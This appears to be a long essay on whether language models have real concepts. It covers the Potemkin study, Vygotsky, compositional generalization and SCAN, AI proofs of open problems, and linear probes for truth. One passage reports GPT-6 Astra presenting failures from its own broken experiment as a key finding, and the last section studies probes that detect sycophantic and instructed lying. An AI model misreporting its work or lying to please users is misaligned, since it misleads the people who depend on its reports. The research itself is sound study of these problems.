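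1. *Classify.* The model says whether an example is an instance of the concept. Economics doctoral students wrote the examples for game theory. For the biases, the examples were 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and three psychologists judged whether each post showed a given bias.
2. *Generate.* The model produces an instance that meets extra conditions, such as an analogy about friendship that uses dialogue and includes the word "gravity".
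3. *Edit.* The model changes an example so that it becomes an instance or stops being one, for example by filling a gap in a haiku.

The researchers measured failure by the *potemkin rate*, which counts only concepts that the model had defined correctly:

potemkin rate = 1 − accuracy.

For classification, where guessing gives 50%, they doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 1. Their overall classification rate of 0.55 therefore means that about 28% of the answers were wrong. The tables below give the share of wrong answers, without the doubling.

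| Model | Classify | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |

Each model generated only one example per concept, so chance could explain many of the differences in the middle column. Simple averages of the seven models show more striking differences between subjects.

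| Subject | Classify | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

Game theory was the easiest subject for classifying and the hardest for generating, while biases were the hardest for classifying and the easiest for generating. If the failures came only from a poor grasp of the concepts, the subjects should have ranked more similarly on the two tasks. To generate a game, a model had to find numbers that met several conditions at once, such as making every payoff different, and a program marked the result. A model could therefore understand a zero-sum game and still fail. Whether a stranger's post shows a particular bias is often a matter of opinion, so some of the classifications marked wrong may be borderline cases, like the bookends that people couldn't agree were furniture.

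GPT-4o's failure with an ABAB rhyme scheme is harder to excuse. When Mancoridis and colleagues asked what the scheme is, it correctly answered that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. They then gave it a four-line poem whose first, second and fourth lines end in "out", "frost" and "lost", and asked it to complete the third, "Lies a lonely cat, sitting ___". By GPT-4o's own definition, the missing word has to rhyme with "out", as "about" does, but it chose "soft". When they asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly said no.

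GPT-4o therefore had the definition and the fact about sounds that it needed, but did not combine them when it chose "soft". The word sounds a little like "frost" and "lost" and suits a sitting cat, so the nearby words may have influenced the choice more than the rhyme scheme did.

Another failure involves the sunk cost fallacy, which is continuing something only because of what one has already invested in it. A model had to add a line to a post that would make the writer show this bias. It suggested "I don't want to waste any more time arguing about this." The line uses words that people associate with the fallacy but expresses the opposite attitude.

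### Whether people would do better

Mancoridis and colleagues say that people who understood the concepts would not make mistakes like these, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the claim. But the researchers supported it with selected examples and didn't give the tasks to people. In one doubtful example, a model had to complete "Further ___" to make an anapest, which is two unstressed syllables followed by a stressed one. "Further" begins with a stressed syllable, so it is hard to see what the right answer would be.

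The blog post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. Its author guesses that people's failure rate would still be below 20% to 30%. But adults in the Johannesburg block study had a gap of about this size between describing the blocks and applying the words, though on a different task. The post also objects that doubling the scores inflates them, but its corrected table makes the scores for generating and editing too low by halving them, although the researchers had not doubled those scores.

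Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a correct definition may not be enough to show understanding. We might not believe that a student understands the quadratic formula, for example, until the student has used it a few times. So they also simulated a stricter exam, in which a model had to define the concept and classify some examples correctly before they credited it with understanding. They then checked whether the model got ten further questions right. When a correct definition was the only requirement, models did so 19% of the time. When they also had to classify four examples correctly, the figure rose to 40%.

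As with the ten-grid puzzles, these figures look low because the model had to get all ten questions right. They correspond to answering about 85% and 91% of single questions correctly. The extra questions identified better models, but even those made mistakes.

If people also fail to apply concepts they can define, the claim that the models' pattern of errors is inhuman loses most of its support. The practical warning still applies, because these models' correct definitions were a poor guide to whether they would use the words correctly.

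### Agreement with themselves

A model that misuses a word may have a stable but mistaken idea of what the word means, or it may have no stable idea. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models produce five instances and five non-instances of each concept. In a separate query, they showed each model its own examples and asked whether each one was an instance of the concept.

GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 30%. In game theory, Claude's judgments agreed with its own examples no more often than expected by chance. The contradiction rate was only about 2% for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering, and between about 5% and 10% for the other five models.

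The researchers conclude that models represent the same concept in conflicting ways. This fits GPT-4o and Claude better than the other models. DeepSeek-V3's classifications conflicted with about 7% of its own examples, but it misclassified 29% of the examples that came from people. Most of its errors could therefore come from a consistent misunderstanding, or from examples that were harder than the ones it would generate. Consistency also doesn't show that a model has the concept. A learner who thinks "zum" means red would hand over red blocks, call every one of them "zum", and be perfectly consistent.

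A third test used questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. When a model got one right, it wrote five related questions and answered them. It also wrote a subtly wrong version of each answer, then graded the answers. The grades differed from the expected ones 31% of the time. In one case, a model correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but then marked its own answer wrong.

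Mancoridis and colleagues call this rate a lower bound on misunderstanding, because it excludes errors the model makes both when answering and when grading. But the rate also includes careless slips, and cases where the model fails to introduce a real error into the version meant to be wrong. This may be why o3-mini, which almost never contradicted itself about its own examples, went wrong 33% of the time on this test.

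### Whether the gap has narrowed

Nobody appears to have published results for these tasks on the leading models of 2026, so there is no direct measure of progress. The original results suggest that reasoning helps with only some parts of the problem. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself less than DeepSeek-V3 and was slightly better at classifying, but it was no better at generating and was worse at editing. A model that reasons before answering can check a candidate word against its own definition, so slips like "soft" are probably rarer now, though this is a guess that would be easy to test.

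*KoAGE* (2026), a study of how models handle new Korean words, provides indirect evidence on whether models use the definitions they know. It gave 13 proprietary models the definitions of words coined before their training data ended. This raised scores by 5.3 percentage points on words a model couldn't define itself, but by only 0.2 points on words it could. If the models knew definitions without using them, supplying the definitions should have helped with both groups of words. So the models may already have been using what they knew, although they may also have had less room to improve on words they could define.

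### Half-formed concepts

The models in the Potemkin study defined words correctly but then misapplied them, so their categories did not have the right extension. This doesn't look like a pseudoconcept, because a child with a pseudoconcept of a dog applies the word to the right animals but would struggle to define it.

Vygotsky also described this pattern, but as a weakness of concepts taught in school. In *The Development of Scientific Concepts in Childhood*, he argues that a taught concept starts from a verbal definition and is only later connected to concrete cases, while an everyday concept develops in the opposite direction. His evidence came from Shif's sentence-completion tests, in which the experimenter told second- and fourth-grade pupils a story in pictures and broke off at the word "because" or "although". Some of the sentences came from social science lessons and others from daily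 life, such as "The train left the tracks because…". The table gives the share of sentences that pupils completed.

| Sentence | Second grade | Fourth grade |
|---|---|---|
| "Because", school material | 79.7% | 81.8% |
| "Because", everyday material | 59.0% | 81.3% |
| "Although", school material | 21.3% | 79.5% |
| "Although", everyday material | 16.2% | 65.5% |

Second-graders did better with material they had learned from a teacher than with everyday events. By fourth grade, the difference had almost disappeared for "because" but not for "although", which children master later. Vygotsky concluded that taught concepts are ahead at first because pupils can use them deliberately, and that everyday concepts then catch up.

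The percentages support that conclusion better than they support the idea that definitions come before use. A pupil could finish a sentence about a lesson by remembering the lesson, without having to decide whether an unfamiliar case fell under a concept. The claim that taught concepts begin as "verbalism" rests more on Vygotsky's theory and on classroom experience than on these percentages.

A model also differs from a pupil who has just heard a definition, because its training text includes thousands of haiku as well as explanations of what a haiku is. But the examples, like the explanations, are all text. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared the properties that people and models list for abstract concepts, and found that models relied too heavily on verbal associations. Larger models did not seem to do better. This reliance on verbal associations is close to what Vygotsky meant by verbalism,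 and the line about wasting time fits that description.

Testing whether a reminder helps is one way to tell a half-formed concept from a complex hidden behind a memorised definition. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, studied a similar gap, between knowing what a character believes and predicting what the character will do. Suppose a shopper picks up a sealed carton of milk that has gone sour. A model may know that the shopper doesn't know the milk is sour and still predict that they will put the carton back.

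Llama 3.1, a small open model, identified the characters' mental states 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour only 28.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing between the two possible answers. Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised its score for predicting behaviour to 63.2%. This is still poor, but it shows that much of the failure came from not using mental states the model could identify. Worked examples raised the same score to 66% but lowered the model's score for judging whether the behaviour was reasonable from 26% to 14%. On another set of stories, the gap between identifying mental states and predicting behaviour was small or absent in all three models that Saxena and colleagues tested.

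*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) argues that models explain procedures and carry them out through separate pathways that aren't automatically connected. The effect of the reminder suggests that putting the relevant knowledge into the prompt can partly connect them. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, describe a messier arrangement in which many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each answer, so cruder ones can override a sound one. People who can explain something can usually do it too, but it isn't safe to assume the same of a model, which may call an act harmful and still do it.

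On that view, GPT-4o might have had a working concept of rhyme, but the nearby words had more influence on its output. Alternatively, its use of the word may never have depended on the definition. If so, its mistakes should follow resemblance even when the definition is in the prompt. For example, it would accept poems that merely sound like haiku and reject real ones on unusual subjects. The Potemkin examples and answers are public, so researchers could check which errors follow resemblance, then repeat the tasks with each model's own definition in the prompt.

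## New combinations of familiar concepts

Defining a haiku and recognising one both involve a single concept. People also combine concepts, often in phrases they have never heard before. Someone who knows what "zum" means can understand "a blue zum block" or "everything that isn't zum" without further teaching.

Such phrases can also expose a learner who uses the wrong basis. Suppose again that "zum" means tall and that most tall blocks are red. If someone asks for a blue zum block, a learner who goes by height fetches a tall blue one, while a learner who thinks "zum" means red finds the request contradictory. A learner who accepts anything tall or red can also fetch the tall blue block, but will look for "a short zum block" too, even though no short block is zum. In a chain complex, the blocks have no common basis, so the word has no constant meaning to carry into a new phrase. Unlike a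 concept abstracted from its examples, a complex stays tied to the cases that formed it, so it can't be combined freely with other concepts.

*Neural networks that overcome classic challenges* (2024) defines *compositional generalization* as the ability to handle new patterns that follow rules for combining simpler elements. Evans's Generality Constraint requires a similar ability of anyone who has concepts. The requirement can't be too strict, because people's concepts don't combine mechanically either. A small elephant is larger than a large mouse, and a goldfish is a typical pet fish but not a typical pet or a typical fish.

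### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks cannot explain the ability to combine familiar concepts in new ways. They rejected connectionism, the view that the mind is a network of simple connected units, and defended the older view that thinking works on symbols, which have parts and a structure as sentences do.

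Fodor and Pylyshyn started from the fact that people who can think one thought can also think closely related ones. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". They called this *systematicity*. Symbols explain it easily, because both thoughts consist of the same three symbols in a different order, and a system that can build one has everything it needs to build the other. But a network could use one unit for the whole thought that John loves Mary and another for the thought that Mary loves John. Nothing in the design of a network guarantees that if it has one of these units, it also has the other.

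A connectionist could answer by building a network that has structured symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that this network would only be the hardware for a symbol system, much as a chip is for a program. According to *Systematicity redux*, connectionism therefore either fails to explain systematicity or explains it by adopting the theory it was meant to replace.

Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that connectionists had never given up structured representations and had made numerous attempts to build them into networks. One well-known method, from Paul Smolensky, stores each person together with a role:

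John ⊗ lover + Mary ⊗ loved.

Each name and role here is a vector, and ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. Swapping the two names gives the thought that Mary loves John. The method is related to the one that stored Washington's birthplace. However, *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) reviewed six years of such models and found it generally unclear whether they met the challenge.

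Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know why thinkers are always systematic. To judge whether a particular network has concepts, we only need to find out whether it is systematic, even if it became so only through training. Finding something like symbols in the network would support the claim that it has concepts, even though it would count against connectionism as a theory of the mind.

### The SCAN test

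Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni studied the question experimentally in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017). In their test, SCAN, a network must translate commands in a tiny artificial language, such as "jump around right and walk twice", into sequences of actions.

1. "Jump around right" means making a full circle in four right turns, with a jump after each turn. This gives RIGHT JUMP RIGHT JUMP RIGHT JUMP RIGHT JUMP.
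2. "Walk twice" gives WALK WALK.
3. "And" puts the two sequences in order, so the answer has ten actions.

Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time, and varied which commands they held out for testing. The table shows the best score on each version of the test.

| Commands kept back for the test | Correct |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
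| Every command that combines "turn left" with other words | 90% |
| Commands that need longer action sequences than any in training | 21% |
| Every command that combines "jump" with other words | 1% |

In the last version, the training data included "jump" by itself many times, along with "walk twice", "run twice" and "look twice", but the networks could not translate "jump twice". They did much better with "turn left" because the training data also included left turns in many different sequences, for other commands such as "walk left".

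*Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) points out that the networks' failure with "jump" reflected a real pattern they had learned from their training data, where "jump" was always a complete command. People set such a pattern aside. If they hear that "dax" is a verb, they know how to use it in "dax twice and then dax again" before they know what it means.

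A follow-up by João Loula and colleagues, *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), made the test fairer by withholding only commands, such as "jump around right", whose words the networks had already seen in other combinations. The networks generalized considerably better but still didn't seem to have learned the rules. Convolutional networks, which process neighbouring words together, also improved on the original scores. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), their errors were unsystematic, so they had not fully mastered any of the rules. Someone following a rule for "twice" should get it right with every verb or with none.

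Even a high score on SCAN may not show that a network has learned the rules. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) introduced a reversed version, where the network is given the actions and must produce the command, and found that networks that did well on SCAN did not necessarily do well on the reversed version. A person who understands "twice" can both follow a command that uses the word and use it to describe someone else's actions.

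*A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes a 2022 study of models that translate sentences into formal queries. Among models trained further on the task, larger ones generally did no better on new combinations, and sometimes did worse. When models only saw examples in the prompt, larger ones did better, but smaller models trained on the task still beat them. Also in 2022, Denny Zhou and colleagues got a language model to solve at least 99% of SCAN, including the long commands, with 14 worked examples, by having it split each command into parts and translate them in turn. The model had already learned ordinary English words like "twice" from its training text, which gave it a large advantage over Lake and Baroni's networks.

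Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, instead had a network practise learning new languages. Each practice round gives nonsense words new meanings. For instance, "dax" might mean a red circle, "lug" a blue circle, and "lug fep" three blue circles. The network then has to work out that "dax fep" means three red circles. In the next round "fep" means something else, so only the ways of combining words carry over.

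Lake and Baroni compared seven models with people on a task of this kind. Only the network with this practice was both systematic and flexible. Purely symbolic models were perfectly systematic but rigid, while ordinary networks were flexible but unsystematic. The network did as well as the human participants and better than ChatGPT and GPT-4, according to Devitt's account for New York University. It matched people closely partly because it had practiced on answers that included typical human mistakes. It also failed on every SCAN command that needed a longer action sequence than those in training. Still, it had a standard design with no symbols built in, so Lake and Baroni had good grounds for saying that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

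### Scale and variety

In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (2025), Florian Redhardt, Yassir Akram and Simon Schug found that enlarging an ordinary network and its training set let it handle new combinations without special practice, as long as training covered enough of the possible combinations. They also proved that the number of units a network needs grows only in proportion to the number of components, although the number of possible tasks can grow much faster. For example, if a task can combine any three of 100 components, there are 161,700 possible tasks.

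In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) studied networks that process images, separately varying the amount of data, the number of concepts and the share of combinations in training. They found that variety produced compositional generalization, while the amount of data alone did not. This is compatible with the previous result, although the two sound opposed, because collecting more data usually brings in more combinations. If the added data were only more photographs of red squares, the network would learn nothing about blue squares.

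When Uselis and colleagues included more combinations, the networks came to represent an object as a sum, with one part for each concept. If colour and shape each contribute a fixed pattern of activations, then

blue circle = blue square + red circle − red square.

A network with this structure can represent a blue circle correctly before it has seen one. Ten colours and ten shapes make 100 combinations, but 19 well-chosen ones determine all the rest. Uselis and colleagues proved that such a structure allows perfect generalization from a few combinations. Describing 20 parts also takes less information than describing 100 separate objects, which fits the theory that learning favours the shortest description of the data. When a network has seen only a few combinations, separating the parts shortens the description very little, and the network can learn each combination whole instead.

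The masking argument still applies. If every square in training is red and every circle is blue, the network can't separate the part of the pattern that belongs to colour from the part that belongs to shape. This also explains the result for "jump", which appeared only in its usual position. Gemma-7B had similar difficulty with "wudsy" rules built from unfamiliar parts.

Simple sums work better for colours and shapes than for many other concepts. "Small" means a different size in "small elephant" than in "small mouse", and "alleged" in "alleged thief" does not describe a kind of thief. Large image networks also have the additive structure only partly. Uselis and colleagues tested two, DINO and CLIP, and found that they handled new combinations better than chance but imperfectly.

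A large language model's training data contains common words in an immense number of combinations, so the model should do much better with "jump" than the SCAN networks did. This is hard to check on the largest models, because outsiders rarely know which combinations the training data contained. Unsolved mathematical problems avoid this difficulty, because no training data contains their solutions.

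### Proofs of open problems

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture. Waves can pile up sharply at one point, but Christopher Sogge conjectured in 1991 that the most extreme focusing is always brief, so waves are much less focused at a typical moment than in the worst case. The proof holds in any number of dimensions and settles two other famous problems, the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture. According to InternetUA's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026), mathematicians had proved local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019 and the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions in 2025.

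Zhang (2026) reports in *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* that the proof depends on a new auxiliary equation. The models produced the proof on 18 October, and by the next day it was also in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step of a proof. Scientific American wrote that Lean certification of another OpenAI proof, about the equations of fluid flow, "all but guarantees its correctness".

OpenAI announced another result on the same day that is even harder to explain as imitation of text. Its model disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which is roughly the conjecture that the time needed to solve a certain basic kind of logic problem must grow exponentially with the problem's size. Most experts believed the hypothesis, and hundreds of papers relied on it. A system that followed verbal associations would have repeated the assumption made in nearly all of those papers.

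Some of the proofs also combine ideas from distant fields. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that a model had disproved the central conjecture on this question. The Decoder quotes a mathematician who concluded that constructions from number theory are far more relevant to such geometry problems than anyone had suspected.

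Henry Yuen described a similar case from his own research. Suppose that two players who share entangled particles play many copies of a game at once. In 2016 Yuen proved that their chance of winning every copy falls at least as fast as an inverse power of the number of copies. Whether it falls exponentially remained open until an AI proved that it does. Yuen wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the AI proof starts where his paper left off and gets past its limits with techniques probably known to specialists in other areas. He had tried the problem on GPT-5.5 only a month earlier, without much progress.

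A proof is a severe test of whether a system can use its concepts together. If a model applied each concept correctly 99% of the time, and a proof had 500 steps, it would get every step right in only 0.7% of attempts (0.99⁵⁰⁰). Models can make many attempts and correct their own work, so a finished proof isn't evidence that they rarely make mistakes. But even with unlimited corrections, a model could not find such proofs by trying steps at random. With ten possible steps at each point, there are 10⁵⁰ ways to take 50 steps, so the model needs some grasp of which ideas are likely to work together.

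A general theorem also covers cases that nobody has examined. A network that recognised triangles by their resemblance to a typical one could not use that idea in a proof about all triangles, because the proof would fail for long, thin ones. A model can safely substitute one idea for another in a proof only if both apply to the same things in every possible case. "Equal-sided triangle" and "equal-angled triangle" meet this condition, and mathematicians routinely make such substitutions without anyone calling the result a pseudoconcept.

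This is the best evidence so far that language models can have real concepts, at least in some areas of mathematics. It also meets Blunden's demand that a concept be useful to a community. The remaining doubt is about how the models found the proof. Yuen found the reasoning document that OpenAI supplied with it "interesting but opaque".

### Whether solving problems shows understanding

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, criticized AI companies for treating famous problems as a benchmark. They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, solving a famous problem was a sure sign of new insights, which other mathematicians spent years discussing and simplifying until students could learn them from a textbook. AI companies often rush to announce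 solutions before anyone has isolated the new ideas.

The medallists are mainly worried about whether people will understand the mathematics, not whether the models do. They even refer to "AI-conceived ideas", which they fear will never become fully alive unless mathematicians develop them and pass them on. Their complaint would still apply if a model had an excellent concept that no human shared. OpenAI partly accepts the point, calling its manuscripts "a form of raw research data", and has asked outside experts to organize groups to make sense of them.

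In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees with the medallists. He accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding changes. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages of human work, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. If understanding can be spread over a community in this way, an opaque proof isn't evidence that its author, human or machine, lacked concepts.

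The same models look less capable on work that is less well defined. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results as it would an employee's. None of the models met that standard on any task. In research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

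Reusing ideas is weak evidence against having concepts. Most people who understand a subject never have an original idea in it, and the proof Yuen described also seems to have succeeded by combining techniques specialists already knew. A mistake in an earlier round of the tests, described by Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) in *We tried to automate Epoch*, is more revealing. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. It could presumably have explained the difference between a result and a fault in the set-up, but it didn't apply that difference to its own experiment, much as GPT-4o didn't apply its definition of a rhyme scheme.

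In another of these tasks, as in Vygotsky's, the model had to form a category from examples. Epoch AI showed Claude Fable 5.1 many graphics in its house style and asked for a new one. The model crammed in too much information, while one of the group's designers produced a clean, simple chart. The comparison favours the designer, who presumably had more practice with the style and more feedback from colleagues. But Hong and colleagues also found more generally that the models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment or picking up patterns from examples.

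### Why mathematics is a favourable case

Mathematical concepts have the form that Vygotsky required of true concepts. Every prime number is prime for the same reason, which is given in the definition. Mathematicians define new terms through older ones, so the concepts also form the kind of system he thought they needed. A model can learn what makes a number prime from the definition, whereas it has to infer what makes something "furniture" or "dishonest" from how people use the words.

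Mathematics also gives a model far more opportunity to find its mistakes. Suppose a model's concept of a continuous function is slightly wrong but classifies every function in its training text correctly. The model can make up new functions, combine them in ways nobody has written about, and try to prove things about them. When a proof depends on the model's error, a proof checker such as Lean will reject it. Developers can use those rejections in training to correct the model on cases that are missing from human writing.

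A checker confirms that the conclusion follows from the definitions, but people still have to make sure that the formal statement matches the original conjecture. Automatic checking also doesn't guarantee equal progress in every field. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch AI's index for mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by three points on software engineering, where tests can also catch many errors automatically.

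Most everyday categories have no agreed definition, and no program can check whether a case belongs to them. For example, a model can invent a new case of dishonesty, such as a person who tells the truth in the hope that nobody will believe it. If the model gets the case wrong, a person has to notice the mistake, and two people may disagree about whether there is one.

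## Reading concepts from a model's activations

Researchers can look in a model's activations for the basis of its answers about dishonesty, since the answers themselves don't show it. They usually use a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict some property of an input, such as whether a sentence is true, from the activations in one layer.

### How a linear probe works

A *linear* probe is the simplest kind. Researchers can make one for truth in four steps.

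1. They collect sentences and label each one true or false.
2. They run each sentence through the model and record *h*, the list of activations in one layer, often at the last word or the full stop.
3. They find a list of numbers *w*, as long as *h*, and a single number *b*, so that *p* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*w · h* + *b*)</sup>) comes out close to 1 for the true sentences and close to 0 for the false ones. The model's own weights stay fixed.
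4. They check the probe on sentences that they left out of its training.

Here *w · h* is the same sum of products as in the French sentences example, and *w* is the direction the probe found. The probe gives the sentence an 88% chance of being true if *w · h* + *b* is 2, and a 12% chance if it is −2.

Researchers often score probes by AUROC, which is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true sentence above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A score near 0 means the probe ranks nearly every pair the wrong way round, which is a sign of a consistent wrong rule, as with BERT on HANS.

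A high probe score shows that the activations carry information about truth and that a weighted sum is enough to extract it. It doesn't show that the model has a concept of truth, because a probe can score well for other reasons.

### What a high score can hide

The probe, rather than the model, may have learned the task. For example, a probe that predicts parts of speech could just learn that "walk" is a verb, as *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out. It would then be right about most uses of "walk" but wrong about "a long walk".

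Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure this. They assigned every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. The table shows results for ELMo, a language model from 2018.

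| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes did equally well on the real task. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units was almost as good at memorising random labels, so its high score on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second, perhaps because individual words are easier to identify in the first.

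*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels comes only from the probe. Its own probing method reached 74% on random labels, although another test had suggested that the method was unusually selective. Random labels are easier to memorise from a layer that clearly identifies each word, whichever probe is used.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on what happens inside models, takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. But selectivity can also be high when the activations encode only another feature that usually accompanies the property. Suppose a network's activations encode only the colour of blocks, and a researcher trains a probe on them to detect height. In the first set of "zum" blocks, the probe would score 95% on height but do little better than guessing on random labels, so its selectivity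 would be high.

If researchers suspect that a probe is detecting a particular property that tends to accompany the concept, they can design a control for that property. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will work when researchers copy them into another run. Early states worked more often than late ones, so a probe could have scored well by detecting only a state's position. The control probes were therefore trained on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes beat the controls by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in another, so they had detected more than position.

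The wording of the input is another likely companion. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how well a classifier could do from simple features of the input, such as combinations of letters, without a language model. Garg called this score the *floor*. The share of the remaining range that a probe covers is then

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

where the ceiling is the best possible score. The table compares these floors with linear probes. The first two rows give the share of variation in location that the predictions account for, and the others give accuracy.

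| What the probe predicts | Floor | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Locations of places around the world | 0.61 | 0.88 to 0.91 |
| Locations of places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 to 0.36 |
| Gender of a chatbot's user | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Othello squares: black, white or empty | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Othello squares: mine, theirs or empty | 0.81 | 0.99 |

For places around the world, the better probe covered 77% of the range above the floor, so the model had learned some geography that can't be inferred from the names. In New York, the probes did no better than predictions based on the spelling of the names, which can include boroughs and street numbers. The conversations about gender came from models playing users of one gender or the other and were full of clues to the user's gender, so the high score neither supports nor rules out the idea that the model keeps track of it.

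The Othello result is more impressive. Placing a tile in Othello can flip the opponent's tiles to the other colour. The floor is the score from a record of who placed each tile, ignoring flips. The linear probe for black and white fell below this floor, but the one for "mine" and "theirs", as seen by the player about to move, was almost perfect. The network must have computed the flips and represented the board as "mine" and "theirs". Training produced this representation, although Wallis may be right that a model could continue a list of moves without representing the board.

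Even so, a probe may find information that no later layer relies on, like the information about ink in Yetman's street map. Vafa and colleagues' Othello network may have had a similar record of the board, although it made little use of the board when learning some new tasks. To test whether a model uses what a probe finds, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's answers change.

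### A direction for truth

On the surface, true sentences have little in common. "Paris is in France" and "A triangle has three sides" differ in subject and wording. If one direction in a model's activations separated true sentences from false ones on every subject, that would be a good sign that the model groups true sentences on a single basis. Many researchers hope that such a direction would help to detect lies, although falsehood isn't the same as lying.

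*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) summarises the early results. Collin Burns and colleagues found a truth direction without labels, by using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. This direction could indicate the truth even when the model gave a wrong answer. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then found that a direction learned from one topic also worked for others.

In one experiment, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on comparisons of numbers and tested them on statements about what Spanish words mean in English. The probes were right 97% of the time. Garg found that a classifier trained on the wording of the same comparisons scored 49%, so the probes relied on information that the wording doesn't supply.

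That experiment used two types of comparison, "larger than" and "smaller than". When Marks and Tegmark trained probes only on "larger than" and tested them on "smaller than", the probe for a smaller model was right 7% of the time and the probe for a larger model 55%. A "larger than" statement is true when the bigger number comes first, and a "smaller than" statement is true when it comes second. The smaller model's probe had apparently learned to detect whether the bigger number came first. When probes are trained on both types, the order of the numbers no longer predicts truth, much as colour doesn't predict height in a balanced set of blocks.

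### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested truth directions on a wider range of statements, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They distinguished five kinds of truth.

- *Definitional*: "A triangle has three sides."
- *Empirical*: "Water boils at 100°C at sea level."
- *Logical*: if *A* implies *B* and *B* implies *C*, then *A* implies *C*.
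- *Fictional*: "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor."
- *Ethical*: the reply "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong" to a short description of what someone did.

The researchers used another model to generate about 1,200 statements of each of the first four kinds, half of them false, and removed the poor ones by hand. The ethical examples came from an existing dataset.

They also built two sets of lies. For *sycophantic lying*, they asked Llama multiple-choice questions about science and mathematics, then asked again with a short biography of an expert, such as a physics professor, and the expert's answer. They counted the reply as a lie if Llama switched from its first answer to the expert's, and as honest if the expert had given Llama's first answer and Llama kept it. Llama agreed with the expert in both cases, so a probe could not tell the lies from the honest replies by detecting agreement.

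For *expectation-inverted lying*, the researchers told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user then expects false statements, so they counted the true ones as lies.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one set | New examples from the same set | above 0.95 |
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| Any one of the five kinds of truth | The two sets of lies | about 0.55 |
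| Sycophantic lying | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | The five kinds of truth | about 0.28 |
| All the sets together | Each set | about as high as the best single probe |

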